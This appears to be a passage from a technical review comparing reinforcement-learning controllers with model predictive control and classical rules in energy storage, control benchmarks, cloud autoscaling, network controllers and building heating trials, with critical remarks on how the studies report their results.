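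The optimiser also planned only as far as midnight, so it would sell any leftover charge for €0.055 per kWh in the evening, even if it had to buy the energy back for €0.09 after midnight. *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perfect foresight as an unattainable upper bound for battery trading, provided the planning horizon is long enough. A plan for the whole year could save more than €7,734, so the €58 gap between MPC and the daily optimiser is not a strict limit on further improvement.

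SAC's poor result does not show that learning cannot work here. MPC used all of the previous day's data, while SAC observed only current demand and solar output, the battery's charge, the tariff, and the time of day and year. Hussain and colleagues also blame short training and a reward that covers only immediate cost. The reward explanation is weak, because with their discount factor a reward one day ahead still counts 91% as much as an immediate one. They report a single SAC result, from the same year it trained on, with no spread over training seeds.

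The optimal plan under perfect foresight is harder to compute for a pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes a plant that cannot pump or generate at low power. With such gaps in the permitted range, an optimiser can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would earn more. The plan it stops at is then only a substitute for the true optimum.

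Park and colleagues compared a learner that could offer only deliverable power with one that paid a penalty for undeliverable offers. Over 48 simulated days outside the training data, the restricted learner earned $3,313 more per day, and its median undeliverable commitment was zero. If that is a median over days, up to 23 of the 48 days could still have had undeliverable commitments.

### Testing a problem before training

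Part of any foresight gap is the value of knowing the future, which training cannot recover. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, propose a test that tries to separate this part from what a learner could gain. It needs a model of the system and recorded data, but no training:

1. Find a range of disturbances wide enough to explain all the recorded trajectories.
2. Draw random disturbances from this range and simulate two MPC controllers. One assumes there are no disturbances, and the other knows them all in advance.
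3. For each simulation, calculate one minus the ratio of the second controller's cost to the first's. The average is the knowledge advantage.
4. If the knowledge advantage is large, check whether the model's prediction errors depend on the state and action. A learnability of zero means that the dependence is no stronger than chance would produce.

The fourth step is necessary because the second controller is a clairvoyant oracle. In the scalar system, even the causal optimum would show a knowledge advantage of about 0.72. The disturbances there are independent of the state and action, so the learnability would be zero.

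Schulte and colleagues then trained PPO and SAC with five seeds each on five simulated problems to check the test's predictions:

| Problem | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | Cost of MPC | Mean cost of the better learner | Seeds that beat MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, noise in the velocity | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pole on a cart, noise in all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
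| Pole on a cart, friction and uneven track missing from the model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.003 | not needed | 1,332.1 | 1,345.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 | 0 of 5 |

The test rejected four problems, and MPC was indeed better on all four. It took 3 to 10 minutes per problem, compared with 21 minutes to 3 hours to tune and train the better learner.

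On the one problem that passed, SAC lowered the cost by 7.6%, far less than a knowledge advantage of 0.98 might suggest. The two figures come from different simulations, but a large knowledge advantage is still a poor predictor of the improvement. MPC with a better friction model might have lowered the cost as much as SAC did. The test also becomes slow for larger systems. With ten measured outputs, finding the range of disturbances took more than two hours.

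### Four learned controllers against a classical one

*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, against LQI, a classical linear-quadratic regulator with an added term that removes lasting errors. The learners' reward was the negative of LQI's cost function.

For a linear system without actuator limits, LQI should therefore be at or near the optimum, and Agyei and colleagues could have reported an optimality gap. Instead, they reported measures that control engineers use, such as tracking error, overshoot, effort and stability margins. A learner that tracks more closely than LQI on a linear system has probably used more effort than the improvement justified, as the controller with k = 1 did in the scalar system.

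The table shows the integral of the squared tracking error and the gain margin, which is how much the loop gain can rise before the system becomes unstable.

| System | Tracking error, LQI | Tracking error, learners | Gain margin, LQI | Gain margin, learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 2.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 40 dB | 1.8–2.5 dB |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 6.0 | 7.1–8.6 | 21 dB | 1.4–2.9 dB |
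| Underwater vehicle | 15.2 | 1.7–7.4 | 25 dB | 13.3–16.5 dB |
| Small quadrotor, real flight | 1.6 | 1.8–2.3 | – | – |

A margin of 1.4 dB means that an actuator about 18% stronger than expected could make the system unstable. LQI's margin on the same two-mass system allows an increase of more than elevenfold. On the reactor, the learned controllers tracked better but had much smaller margins, a safety problem that would not show up in a comparison of tracking error alone.

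The learners did better in a stress test that combined rudder limits, dynamics missing from the model, a disturbance and noise on the underwater vehicle. LQI began to oscillate without bound, while all four learners remained stable, with overshoots of 20% to 58%. But this LQI lacked the standard protection against its integral term building up when the rudder reaches its limit, and it used the same cost weights on every system. Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that these weights may not be the best and do not claim that the learners would beat a dedicated robust controller.

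The main tables show results from the best of five seeds. On the underwater vehicle, TD3's settling time was 2.8 seconds with the best seed and 3.5 seconds on average across all five.

The study also reports failures during training, which is unusual for an engineering comparison. On the underwater vehicle, DDPG averaged 106 episodes with an unstable or unbounded response, TD3 108, PPO 1,096 and TD-MPC2 3,972. Yet after training, TD-MPC2 had the smallest average overshoot (2.0%) and TD3 the largest (11.1%). An engineer who used final overshoot to choose an algorithm for training on a real vehicle would therefore pick the one that lost control most often while learning.

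### A simple rule for cloud servers

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies autoscaling entirely in simulation. Autoscaling adjusts the number of running copies of an online service to match demand. The work comes from Workday AI Research, part of a business-software company, and George Washington University.

The conventional rule adjusts the number of copies to keep processor use near 70%. The researchers compared it with six learning algorithms and a random controller on six traffic patterns, with five seeds each. This produced 240 test runs but only 30 trained controllers, because each learner trained on one pattern and was tested on all six.

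The rule had the lowest cost on every pattern among controllers that averaged fewer than 100 violations. DDPG's cost was a third to a half of the rule's because it always ran a single copy, but it had up to 989 violations per test. Zhang and colleagues define a violation as a step with slow responses or too many errors. A test has only 240 steps, so the printed counts cannot match this definition.

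On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost, and SAC had 73% fewer at 48% higher cost. The training reward penalizes one violation as much as running 100 copies for one step. If the printed counts are right, both learners did better than the rule on bursty traffic under that weighting. On a sudden spike, the rule had fewer violations than any learner, although the abstract suggests the opposite.

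### Searching for the largest shortfall

An average over sampled conditions may miss the ones in which a controller fails. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, by Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, describes REGUARD, a program that searches for such conditions. They tested it on Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data; Park, which assigns jobs to servers; and Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video.

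The search works as follows:

1. A second reinforcement learner sets the conditions step by step, such as bandwidth or job size, within limits chosen by the operator.
2. The controller under test and the reference controllers run separately under these conditions.
3. The second learner's reward is the best reference's performance minus that of the controller under test, so it learns to widen the difference.

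Conditions in which every controller fails score low in the search, because the references fail too. Sage and Park each have three established rules as references. Pensieve's reference is a planner that knows the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video.

| Controller | Average gap on ordinary recordings | Average gap in the conditions found | Reported reduction by added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
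| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79% |
| Pensieve | reported on a log scale | about 5,600 times the ordinary gap | 85% |

The headline range of 43% to 64% therefore covers only Sage and Park. In one case, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, one of its three reference rules. Park systematically sent most jobs to a slow server while at least one fast server was idle on 98% of steps.

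The references only stand in for the true optimum, which may be better. But choosing the best of three rules after the run uses hindsight, and perhaps no controller could match that choice in advance. Hè and colleagues prove that the gap found is close to the largest one if both the search and the reference are close to optimal. They don't prove that this condition holds, so larger gaps may exist.

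To reduce the gaps, REGUARD compares the controller's decisions with those of the better reference and turns recurring mistakes into simple rules. For example, one rule keeps the fastest server available when a slow one is much busier. The rules change an action only in states they classify as risky, and the original controller needs no retraining. Retraining it on difficult conditions often made it worse on ordinary ones.

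The reported reduction for Park compares the remaining gap of 9.1% with the 43.5% gap above. The unprotected gap in the protection experiment itself was 33.5%, which makes the reduction 73%. Further rounds of searching and adding rules lowered the average gap found to 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park. These smaller gaps could mean that few weaknesses remain or that the search has become worse at finding them.

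A worst-case gap does not measure how often the conditions that produce it occur. If Park met conditions with a gap of 43.5% once in 1,000 sessions, its average gap would rise by only about 0.04 percentage points. An operator therefore needs the average to estimate typical performance and the worst-case search to find rare failures, although neither counts safety violations.

### Field trials

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned controller and MPC for about a month each on a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. The researchers knew of only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes.

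MPC ran in early 2023 and the learned controller in early 2025, so the weather differed. For each controller, the researchers fitted a line relating daily energy use to outdoor temperature, then compared the slopes. They also fitted energy use against the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which excludes any savings from letting the house get colder.

| Measure | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Learned controller |
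|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4–30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6–38.4%) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor and outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3–15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9%) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied occupants | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The learned controller saved more energy than MPC on the first measure and less on the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. Its advantage on the first measure came from keeping the house colder. Under the learned controller, the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants exceeded the 10% limit that engineers usually accept.

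The occupants complained three times while the controller was running. The first complaint came on the second day, after the house had become cold, while the controller was still learning how much weight to give comfort. After a month, most of its settings were still changing, and in its model, sunshine cooled the house. The intervals in the table reflect only variation between days, because the trial had one learner in one house.

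*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2022 trial on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, run with the equipment company Trane Technologies. The learned controller, BCOOLER, used 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's own controllers and met the comfort limits about as often. It could guarantee that its actions would stay within set limits, but could only predict whether future temperatures would stay within theirs.

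Neither trial measured how far its controller was from the optimum. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reports a study in which Silvestri and colleagues compared their SAC controller with a near-optimal reference in simulation and also tested it in a real building. In simulation, it kept the temperature as well as an ideal MPC but used 29% more energy. In the building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best conventional rule and used no more energy.

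The 29% applies only to the simplified model, so it does not give the gap in the real building. After a trial, engineers could feed the recorded weather and occupancy into a model of the building and compute the plan that would have used the least energy. The result would depend on the model's accuracy, but it would give a rough idea of how much energy a better controller could still save.
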